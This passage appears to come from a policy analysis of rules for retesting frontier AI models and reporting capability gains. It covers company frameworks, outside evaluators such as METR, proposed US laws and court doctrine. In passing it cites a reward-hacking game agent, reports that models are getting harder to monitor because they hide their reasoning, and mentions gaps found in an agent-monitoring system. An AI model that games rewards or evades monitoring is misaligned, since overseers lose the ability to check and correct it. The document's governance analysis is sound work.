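The exception for unchanged models is circular in the same way as the FRONTIER Act's "substantial modification", because a company may need to test a model to find out whether it has changed. The exception for an imminent release could end a model's updates altogether. If an update is due in June and the company plans to release a better model in July, it can skip the June update. By the next due date, the older model may no longer be among the company's most capable, and the six-monthly duty would then no longer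 apply to it, although customers may keep using it for years.

### Added training compute

From October 2024, Anthropic repeated its comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated post-training improvements, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so doubling both produces a fourfold rise.

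A compute trigger suits large new training runs, because a developer can plan the test before the run begins, but it misses most changes to a released model. A post-training run that uses 1% of the original training's computing power falls far short of a fourfold increase, yet it could teach the model to use hacking tools. The six-month alternative covered such changes, but only after a delay.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July has no compute trigger. Instead, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. It must publish an analysis sooner if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, or if it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. In the second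 case, the finding starts a 30-day deadline.

Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because of a collective action problem. If one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, so Anthropic no longer promises to meet its strictest safety standards regardless of what its rivals do. That explains why it changed its promises about safeguards better than it explains why it dropped the compute trigger. The policy's remarks on testing are more relevant, since Anthropic says there that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold.

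The new schedule can detect gains from tools and prompts, which the compute trigger missed. But the policy only requires each report to include evaluation results for every covered model. It doesn't expressly require new tests, so an unchanged model could appear in several reports with the same scores. The policy requires an earlier analysis in two situations, but neither covers a discovery about a model already on the market. A report only has to be complete up to 30 days before publication, so a discovery made just after that cutoff could go unreported for about seven months, until the next report.

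Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a better trigger for retesting a retrained model. When a post-training run ends, the company checks various versions of the model for a "material capability change", however little compute the run used. It considers the model's size, origin, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. The company does a full assessment only if the new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if it believes the increase could materially undermine its case that the risks are acceptable.

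A run that improved only the model's hacking ability might barely affect its general scores. Google DeepMind may add light tests for dangerous capabilities at this stage, but it doesn't promise to. A law that copied this trigger should make those tests compulsory.

### New tools and wider access

A developer knows in advance when it will give its model a web browser or a network scanner, so it can test the combination first. The Code's glossary counts versions with different tools as the same model, which avoids any argument over whether a tool changes the model or only the system around it. The Code also requires the full tests to match the model's expected use, including any software that the developer knows people already use with similar models.

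A model should also be tested again when more people get access to it, even if the model and its tools stay the same, because more people will be looking for what it can do. Suppose each user has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a particular dangerous technique within a year. The chance that anyone finds it is 0.02% with 200 trusted testers, but nearly 100% with 10 million users. OpenAI introduced a mandatory evaluation for its Astra model before broader internal use, although that evaluation concerns alignment (how the model tends to behave) rather than what it can do.

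These triggers work for changes the developer makes. They miss the tools that customers build for themselves, which the developer may never see.

### More inference compute

A developer that raises the limit on tokens per task should first test the model at the new limit. But users can also afford more tokens when prices fall. Suppose a release test allowed 10 million tokens per attempt at $10 per million, or $100 per attempt. If the price later drops to $2 per million, the same $100 buys 50 million tokens, more than the 30 million that models needed to finish AISI's 20-hour network attack. The developer has not raised any limit, so a rule based on limits would not require a new test. A law could instead require one when the amount spent per attempt in the release test would buy three times as many tokens.

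That trigger would still miss methods that make better use of the same number of tokens. It would also be hard to apply to open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own hardware, and no single company sets the price.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives further post-training, riskier integrations and serious incidents as examples of reasons to update a Model Report. Unlike the Code, it doesn't mention inference compute, but its list is not exhaustive. It also treats any one-time attempt to elicit a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, which is a good reason to test again when users have more inference compute.

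### How three companies handle a surprising result

In December 2025, nine of the 12 published company policies addressed how often to test, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The exceptions were the policies of Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI. The current documents of the three largest US developers differ in their triggers and their responses.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
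|---|---|---|---|
| Regular schedule | Risk Report every three to six months | No fixed interval for capability assessments | Decision every six months on whether to update the Model Report |
| Events that prompt a new look | Release of a significantly more capable model; significantly riskier model in internal use | First external release; end of a post-training run | Release of an updated model; reason to believe the risks have materially changed |
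| Response to a worrying result | Risk analysis, then a decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Closer analysis and a response plan | Further safeguards, an updated Model Report, or both |

OpenAI's wording is looser than the Code's. The Code requires an updated report every six months unless an exception applies, whereas OpenAI commits to deciding whether to update. The Code's exception for unchanged models applies only if capabilities, tendencies and affordances have all stayed the same, while OpenAI's requires only that capabilities "have not materially changed". A new tool would therefore end the exception under the Code, but OpenAI would first have to judge whether the tool made a material difference. OpenAI's document is a public summary, so the full framework it gives the AI Office may be stricter.

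Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches one, the company analyses the risk and draws up a response plan, which usually means more safeguards. If the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may simply move the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious, but a reporting law should still require the company to disclose the result first. Otherwise, the regulator may never learn that the model reached the threshold.

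The company may also test more often if the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer has become too small. None of the three comes closer than this to treating a wrong expectation as a reason to act. Otherwise, their responses depend on risk thresholds and on whether the risk remains acceptable. A model that far exceeded its developer's predictions but stayed below every threshold might prompt no response.

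OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the greater transparency of the Risk Reports but says they still rely largely on self-reporting.

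Companies also need to revise these frameworks as models improve. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that its original Preparedness Framework, mostly written in December 2023, was obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. A list of triggers in a statute could become outdated just as quickly, so a regulator should be able to add to it.

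### Evidence from outsiders

The remaining trigger is evidence from outside the company, like the tweet from which OpenAI learned what GPT-3 could do with JavaScript. Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to monitor their models after release. Its suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, public leaderboards, and watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media. Companies must take these methods into account but need not use them all.

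Monitoring can find abilities that nobody at the company thought to test. It is much less likely to find abilities that users keep secret, as criminals have good reason to do. Captured malware may reveal a capability, but only after an attacker has used it.

The Code therefore also requires a deliberate search by outsiders. A company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need the second version because a model that refuses to help with an attack can appear unable to help. The company must also let them read the model's written reasoning, if it is available. Models that count as "similarly safe or safer" are exempt, so an ability that their light benchmarks missed may remain undetected.

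Evaluators can publish their findings, and the company can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of them, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. Because that is about six weeks, a law should set a much shorter deadline for telling the regulator, starting when the company receives the findings.

The Code also bars companies from retaliating against these evaluators, as long as the evaluators follow rules such as not using their access in ways that endanger the public. An ordinary customer who discovers a dangerous ability by accident, perhaps while breaking the terms of service, doesn't get this protection and may choose not to report it.

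Many outside claims of a capability gain will be wrong, and a developer can't run a full assessment after every social media post. A law could require a new test when someone supplies enough detail to repeat the result: the model version, the prompts, the tools, the token budget and a record of the run. If the developer could neither reproduce the result nor rule it out within, say, 10 business days, it would file a provisional report.

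### Adverse event reporting

Other industries have public systems for collecting outside evidence. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) compares 11 such systems, mostly in medicine, transport and cybersecurity, and proposes a similar one for AI. Developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. Customers and other users could voluntarily report harms, including less serious ones. Regulators would widen the criteria as they learned which reports were useful.

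Under the proposal, a developer that reported promptly and openly would avoid punitive enforcement unless it had been wilfully negligent or committed misconduct. This protection follows the example of the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports from pilots and others and shields them from some penalties, such as suspension of a flying certificate.

An actual event triggers each report, which Gailmard and colleagues consider an advantage because it leaves companies less discretion than when they assess their own risks. But a capability gain can come before any such event, so the system would need a second category for capability findings, with its own form for recording the test conditions.

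They also warn that reports mean little without base rates, such as how many people use a model and for what. Ten reports of harmful medical advice could come from a hundred conversations or a hundred million. Base rates matter less for capabilities, since one success that others can reproduce is enough to show that a model can do something. The regulator would still need the number of attempts to judge how reliably the model does it.

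Someone also has to investigate the reports. In medicine, RADAR, a partnership between academics and regulators founded in 1998, investigated individual cases and identified harmful drug reactions faster than the Food and Drug Administration did alone. A regulator could similarly fund outside laboratories to try to reproduce the most serious AI findings.

Gailmard and colleagues propose sending reports through existing agencies where possible, so a report of a failure in an AI medical device would go to the drug regulator. This works less well for a general-purpose model's hacking ability, which could affect hospitals, banks and power companies at once. Capability findings should go to a single office that can test models and alert the other agencies.

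### When a modifier becomes the provider

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models fall on the provider, normally the original developer. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give an indicative test for when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider. The test is met if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original has systemic risk and the modifier can't find out or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

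If the original developer used 6 × 10²⁵ operations, a modifier would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁵ to become a provider. A company that used 10²³ operations to fine-tune the model on records of successful cyberattacks would be at less than 1% of that limit, even if the model could then carry out attacks twice as long. Another company might use 40% of the original compute to teach the model Icelandic, and would become a provider without adding any dangerous skill.

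Connecting a model to tools requires no training, so the test can't detect gains from tools, however large. It would also miss most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied, because adding them took little computing power.

The compute test is still useful because modifiers can usually estimate their own computing power, and the high limit spares thousands of small businesses from the full duties of a frontier developer. A law could keep the test for deciding who becomes a provider, and require modifiers below the limit only to report any listed dangerous capability they find.

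### Who should report a downstream gain

When a customer's tools produce a gain in a model that the developer hosts, the developer should normally file the report, because it can repeat the test, check whether other customers could produce the same gain, and restrict access if necessary. But the customer may be the only one who knows about the gain.

Gailmard and colleagues propose voluntary reporting by customers. This makes sense for a shop that uses a chatbot to answer emails, but it is harder to justify for a security company that builds an automated hacking tool on someone else's model and tests it every day. US medical device rules require manufacturers, importers and the facilities that use the devices to report problems, while patients and individual health professionals may do so voluntarily. An AI law could likewise require reports from businesses that test or sell products in the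 listed fields, such as cybersecurity and biology, and accept voluntary reports from everyone else.

The customer should be able to report to the regulator instead of the developer, because it may want to keep its software secret or fear losing access to the model. The regulator could then tell the developer which version to retest and under what conditions. The Code already calls for companies to tell customers and modifiers how to report serious incidents to the company or the AI Office. Extending this to capability findings would be a small change.

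Retesting rules are harder to apply to open-weight models, because the original developer can't withdraw the copies or see how people use them. Whoever fine-tuned the model knows most about the result, but may be anonymous or in another country. If the law put the whole duty on modifiers, many gains would go unreported. If it held the original developer responsible for every modified version, the developer would have to track thousands of models it did not make.

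The law could divide the work between the original developer and those who modify the model. Modifiers would report any listed capability they found in their own versions. The original developer would report what it learned from monitoring, and would retest its model every six months with the best publicly available tools and fine-tuning methods. It would not have to test each modified version, but it would learn roughly what a skilled outsider could make the model do. A report would give the likely targets of an attack time to strengthen their defences, even though nobody could recall the model.

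Under the Code, monitoring ends when the developer retires a model from the market, but people can keep using and modifying copies of an open-weight model long afterward. A public body such as AISI would have to retest the most widely used of these retired models, since no company would still have a duty to do so.

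## How developers could game the threshold, and who can check

A retesting schedule forces a developer to run tests, but the developer may still decide how much effort to put in, which tasks to use and what to record. Suppose the law requires a report once a model can carry out four-hour cyberattacks, and a released model can carry out ten-hour ones. If the law is carelessly drafted, the developer can test with a small token budget, measure three hours and comply without reporting the capability to the regulator.

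### Rules that rely on a proxy

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the legal research institute LawAI, explains why rules fail in this way. Legislators often can't describe what they want to prevent in terms that anyone could apply, so they regulate a proxy, something easier to measure that usually goes with it. Governance misspecification occurs when the proxy doesn't serve the rule's purpose. The term comes from AI safety research. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for winning. The agent never finished the course, because it scored more by circling to collect the same bonuses repeatedly.

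A proxy can be too narrow. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so they were never "in orbit" and the treaty did not cover them. A proxy can also be too broad. In 2011, Nevada's law on driverless cars turned out to cover ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it.

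Some proxies become outdated even if no one games them. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by their theoretical speed. The government raised the threshold from 195 million operations per second in 1991 to 85 billion in 2000. By then, anyone could link ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept using theoretical speed as its measure until 2006.

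A law on capability gains needs two proxies, a test score for what the model can do and a baseline for what people had reason to expect. As the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer pointed out, a speed limit of 55 forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but it is much easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely".

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends that lawmakers state a rule's purpose in its text, regularly review whether the proxy still serves that purpose, and let regulators update the rule quickly. But updates can come late. When the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its chips to comply and kept selling them there. Commerce announced a rule to close the gap a year after the original restrictions, and it took effect less than a week later. A law on capability gains should therefore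 close foreseeable gaps from the start.

### Weak testing

A developer whose release test sets the baseline has a reason to raise that baseline by testing hard at release, and then to test lightly afterwards. A minimum elicitation standard would prevent this. It would set a minimum token budget, number of attempts and set of tools, and require testers to use a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous tasks. Every retest would need at least as much effort as the release test. The law could also require developers to put as much effort into testing for dangerous capabilities as they put into the scores they advertise, because a company trying to impress customers has no reason to hold back.

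The remedy costs money. Suppose a cyber test has 100 tasks and the standard requires ten attempts at each, with 50 million tokens per attempt. At $10 per million tokens, one round costs $500,000, compared with $25,000 at 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A large developer would hardly notice the difference, but a small one might. Companies may also treat the minimum as sufficient, even after attackers have found better methods. The regulator should set the numbers, rather than having them fixed in the statute, and revise them at least once a year.

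A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use, and this may be getting harder to detect. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The law should therefore not blame a developer for a low score if the developer met the elicitation standard, but it should still require a report when later evidence shows that the model had the ability.

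### A favourable choice of benchmarks

Suppose five independent tests of hacking skill would each detect a particular gain 90% of the time. A developer that runs all five and chooses which result to submit has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of getting at least one result that misses the gain. The law can remove that choice by naming the tests in advance and requiring the developer to file every result.

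If the named tests are public, the developer can train its model on them, even by accident. That inflates the release score, so a later improvement in real hacking skill may hardly show. A secret test set held by a public body such as AISI avoids this problem, but the developer can't examine the tasks when it disputes a result. The public body may also have to run the test on the developer's computers, where the developer could record the tasks, so each use makes the set a little less secret.

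Any fixed set of tasks also becomes less useful over time, because capabilities become harder to measure as they grow, as Kinniment and colleagues found with AI research skills. When the regulator replaces a test, it should run the old and new versions on the same models to convert the old baseline to the new scale. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that replacing tests one at a time is not enough, and that oversight systems should be able to detect when their measures are losing accuracy. A regulator could do this by keeping a public and a secret set of tasks of equal difficulty. If a developer's models scored 40% on both sets and later scored 70% on the public tasks but only 45% on the secret ones, the public score would no longer be a good guide to ability.

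### Many small releases

If the baseline stays frozen until the next report, a developer can't avoid reporting a large gain by spreading it over small updates. But the developer could get around this by giving each update a new name and a new safety file. Suppose a model can carry out two-hour attacks, each of the next six releases multiplies that time by 1.4, and the law requires a report when a result is more than double the baseline. If every release starts with a new baseline, the developer never has to report, even though the last model can carry out 15-hour attacks. If the baseline carries over, the developer must report the third release (5.5 hours) and the sixth (15 hours).

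The law then has to define which models share a baseline. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, has a usable definition in its section on emergency orders, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a dangerous model. Unless an order says otherwise, it would also cover any model made by modifying the original's weights, including by fine-tuning it or merging it with another model, and any later model trained "in substantial part" on the original's outputs. A reporting law could use the same wording, although developers would argue about what "substantial" means.

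Adding up gains also triggers reports about ordinary progress. In the example, a developer that had planned every step would still have to report every third release. That is tolerable if the report is short, and a developer can avoid it by filing an accurate forecast, provided the law also deals with padded forecasts and, where it uses trend lines, refitted ones.

### Not looking

The AI Incident Reporting Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, applies only to what a developer knows or reasonably believes, and a developer that runs no tests may never learn of a dangerous capability. Requiring developers to test the listed capabilities on a schedule removes the advantage of not testing, especially if the law counts an unavailable result as a miss, as the Basel rule does for banks.

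A legislature or regulator can list only the capabilities that somebody has thought of, and a safety team that spends all its time on compulsory tests won't discover the others. The law could reserve part of the required testing time for open-ended testing, which the Code of Practice already requires. It would be hard to check how well a developer had done the open-ended testing, but a log of the hours spent and the methods tried would at least show whether the developer had done almost nothing.

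### Rewriting the record

Companies revise the standards they judge themselves by, sometimes for good reasons and in public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes to the company's policy. The danger for a reporting law is that a developer could quietly change the baseline after an awkward test result. The remedy is for the developer to deposit the baseline with a third party at release, along with the test logs and the code that scored them.

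A collection of such files from several companies would attract thieves. METR, which handles confidential information from AI developers, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for access to public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

A cheaper and safer option is to deposit only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. If the developer later changes even one number, the file no longer produces the same code. But a hash can't show that the original file was accurate, and the regulator can't read the baseline until the developer hands the file over. A developer could also deposit hashes of several different forecasts and later reveal only the one that suits it, so the law should allow only one current baseline for each model. The developer should also keep a copy of the released model,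 because nobody can repeat the original test without it.

If a developer runs a test and leaves it out of the deposit, a checker can discover it only with access to the company's internal records or staff.

### METR's work inside Anthropic

Before METR got such access, it had reviewed Anthropic's work several times. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that offered little evidence about the overall risk. In September, METR (2026) assessed the model Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from information Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR had ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the published summary. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of another review, which METR released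 in October, but it neither did so nor redacted anything, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

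On 5 November, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment and held about 15 interviews. They took no payment except free tokens, which they used mostly to analyse data. They estimated that Anthropic's score on its capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

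Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. If a law required a report at 1.5 times, a developer that could choose its own analysis could avoid reporting without falsifying data. The law needs to fix both the tests and the method of analysis in advance.

METR's review of Anthropic's August report shows how much can depend on wording near a threshold. Anthropic said publicly in the report that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures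 that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but concluded that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the November assessment, writing that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

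Anthropic's public statement may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. A reporting law can prevent such disputes by requiring the developer to file the estimate and its range instead of a statement that the estimate is above or below the threshold. A reader who saw "1.97, and possibly above 2" would not need METR to interpret the result.

### What redaction hides

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed most of the key evidence. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether a finding depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning.

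Parliament cannot check the redacted material either. The chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions in METR's report, and the company refused to provide the unredacted version. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing information could accelerate other AI developers. She accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

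Anthropic has a serious reason to withhold the evidence from rivals, because publishing research methods could speed up the progress that worries METR. That reason doesn't apply to a regulator that can keep the evidence confidential. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A reporting law could instead give a regulator routine access, without a dispute over each document.

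### Invited assessors and licensed verifiers

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced similar agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The month before, METR described a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. The two testers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities.

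The FRONTIER Act would replace invitations with a legal duty for the largest developers.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors | FRONTIER's verification organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary | Voluntary | Required by law, if the bill passes |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with OpenAI | All information reasonably necessary for the assessment |
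| Company's control over publication | Can require narrow redactions but can't veto | Can redact confidential information and request delays | Can redact on listed grounds, and the government can review the redactions |

A verification organisation would send each assessment to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The assessment would have to describe any material limits on the organisation's access. The developer would have to publish a copy within 30 days, redacting only what was reasonably necessary to protect such things as trade secrets and public safety. The government could see the unredacted version and supporting materials on request. Both the developer and the verification organisation would have to keep those materials for at least five years, so the developer could not dispose of the only copy.

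The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. That power would help deter weak testing, because a developer would know that somebody else might repeat its test.

Each developer would choose its own verifier, which is the weak point. The bill requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and directs the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest. It forbids developers to tie payment to the results of a separate compliance audit, but not to the results of the verifier's own assessments. A verifier would have a reason to be strict, because it could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill makes verifiers immune from claims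 over catastrophic harm except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. If a regulator assigned the verifiers, developers could not shop for a lenient one, but the regulator might have few to assign.

Independent verifiers could be scarce, since METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Under FRONTIER, no developer would have to hire a verifier until a year after the government licensed the first one with room for a client. Congress's audit office would report every year on how many verifiers there were and how independent they were.

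### Whether strict rules discourage testing

The main objection to all these remedies is that companies will test less if the results can only hurt them. Suppose a test costs $500,000 and has a 20% chance of revealing a gain that the company must report, and reporting it costs $5 million in lawyers, staff time and lost business. Skipping the test saves $1.5 million on average. If the law requires the test, a regulator will easily notice that the result is missing, so any penalty above $1.5 million removes the advantage. New York's maximum penalty for a first violation of its AI law is $1 million. If the government made reports confidential and cut the cost of each one to $500,000, skipping the test would save only $600,000, and New York's maximum would be enough.

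The objection is therefore strong against a law that only penalises bad results, and much weaker against one that requires tests and keeps the burden of reporting low. It remains strong for tests beyond the legal minimum, because no penalty can force developers to run them. Those tests are often the most likely to reveal something nobody expected.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would make reporting easier and less risky for developers. Reports would be exempt from public-records requests, and filing one would not waive trade-secret protection. A developer could report before it had all the facts and add the rest later, and the Secretary would have to consider good faith when setting a penalty. The bill would also bar the use of reports, and any material created solely to prepare them, in court against the developer.

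That protection does not cover ordinary results from tests the developer ran for its own purposes. A lawyer might still advise a developer not to run an extra test, because the logs could be used against it in a lawsuit. Congress could extend the protection to the logs, but then people harmed by a model might be unable to prove that its developer knew of the danger. Protecting only the report seems the better compromise, provided the law also requires the most important tests.

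The bill's ban on using a developer's reports to regulate it could undermine the baselines. If a regulator counted a developer's missed forecasts and then required it to use its release tests as the baseline instead, the developer could argue that this was regulation based on its reports. The regulator could reply that it was enforcing the reporting duty, which the bill allows. Congress should expressly allow regulators to use reports to score forecasts and set baselines.

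Neither federal bill protects employees who report a concealed test result. FRONTIER would create a confidential reporting channel for the public, but only for critical safety incidents. It doesn't forbid companies from punishing employees who use the channel. Employees are often the only people who know that a company ran five tests and submitted one, or that an engineer found a dangerous ability and nobody wrote it down. A reporting law should let employees, contractors and outside evaluators take such evidence to the regulator and forbid retaliation against anyone who does so in good faith.

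## Whether a court could enforce the threshold

An employee's evidence that a company hid a test result is of little use unless a court can penalise the company. In the United States, the company would probably argue that the law was unclear about what it had to report, or that it didn't know about the gain in time. It might also challenge the regulator's power to set the threshold, or claim that a duty to report violates its freedom of speech.

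### Fair notice

Under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, a law that imposes penalties is void for vagueness if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess what it means. The Supreme Court explained in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) that a vague law gives people no warning and leaves officials free to decide case by case whom to punish.

Courts tolerate more vagueness in rules for businesses. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a local licensing rule for shops that sold items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It reasoned that a business can read the rules in advance and ask officials what they mean, and that civil penalties are less severe than criminal ones. A law that punishes only knowing violations is also less likely to punish innocent people. Courts would normally apply this more lenient standard to a reporting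 duty with civil penalties.

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing clause that covered earlier crimes involving a "serious potential risk of physical injury" and required judges to assess that risk by imagining the typical version of each crime. The Court added that it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. A rule that compares a real test result with a recorded figure therefore avoids the problem in *Johnson*. The AI Incident Reporting Act's cyber clause covers capabilities that "could" materially enable attacks, so a court would have to imagine more, but the clause would probably survive under the lenient test.

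A court is more likely to rule against the government in a particular case than to strike down the whole law. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of its own rule on toxic waste but cancelled the company's fine, because the company could not have known of that reading beforehand. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings of indecency against broadcasters because the regulator had tightened its policy after the programmes aired. A regulator that narrowed the margin for capability gains in June would risk losing in court if it penalised a developer for a result from May.

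European courts also require penal laws to be foreseeable, but they expect businesses to work harder at understanding them. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of selling medicines without a pharmacist complained that the definition of a medicine was unclear. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint, partly because he could have taken legal advice.

### How "material" survives

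US securities law has relied on the word "material" for decades without defining it by a number. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. For events that may never happen, the Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that materiality depends on both how probable the event is and how large it would be.

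Companies and auditors often treated errors below 5% as immaterial. In 1999 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) staff accepted 5% as a starting point but not as a complete answer, because a small error could, for example, turn a loss into a profit. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected another fixed test in *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011). The maker of a cold remedy had argued that reports of users losing their sense of smell could not be material until there were enough of them to be statistically significant. The Court disagreed because doctors and regulators act on weaker evidence.

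The securities test works because it specifies who the fact must matter to. The AI laws and bills use "material" without specifying anyone. A legislature could borrow the test and call a gain material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person in charge of the model's safeguards would consider it important in deciding whether to change them. But lawsuits and official guidance gave "material" its meaning in securities law. Only a few companies train frontier models, so courts might take many years to give the word a meaning in AI law.

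A numerical margin would avoid the wait, but a gain just below it could still be dangerous. The law could penalise any failure to report a gain above the margin, and penalise failure to report a smaller gain only if the developer knew it was material. The knowledge requirement would make the vaguer duty to report smaller gains easier to defend in court.

### What the developer has to know

Suppose an automated test on Monday shows a model carrying out a ten-hour cyberattack, but nobody reads the log until Friday. The reporting deadline could start on either day, depending on what the law requires the developer to know.

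Actual knowledge is the hardest standard for a regulator to prove. In *Intel v. Sulyma* (2020), a case about a pension fund, the Supreme Court held that a man did not have actual knowledge of the contents of documents he had received but not read. A developer could similarly say that it did not know about a capability gain recorded in logs that nobody had read. It could not protect itself by telling staff to leave the logs unread, because courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge. *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) defines wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation.

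A company's knowledge may also be spread among its staff. One engineer may have seen the ten-hour result while only a colleague knows that the safety file records two hours. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals and approved a jury instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to combine employees' knowledge, particularly where a law requires intent, so a reporting law should state whether it treats that combined knowledge as the company's.

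The AI Incident Reporting Act applies when a developer knows or "reasonably believes" that something reportable has occurred. Read literally, this wording requires someone to actually hold the belief, so it would excuse a developer that carelessly failed to draw the obvious conclusion. FRONTIER, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, instead starts its 72-hour deadline when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The developer must know the facts, but a court decides what a reasonable company would have concluded from them. The bill's 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers starts only when the developer "discovers" the incident, so the clock for the most urgent reports may start later than the 72-hour clock.

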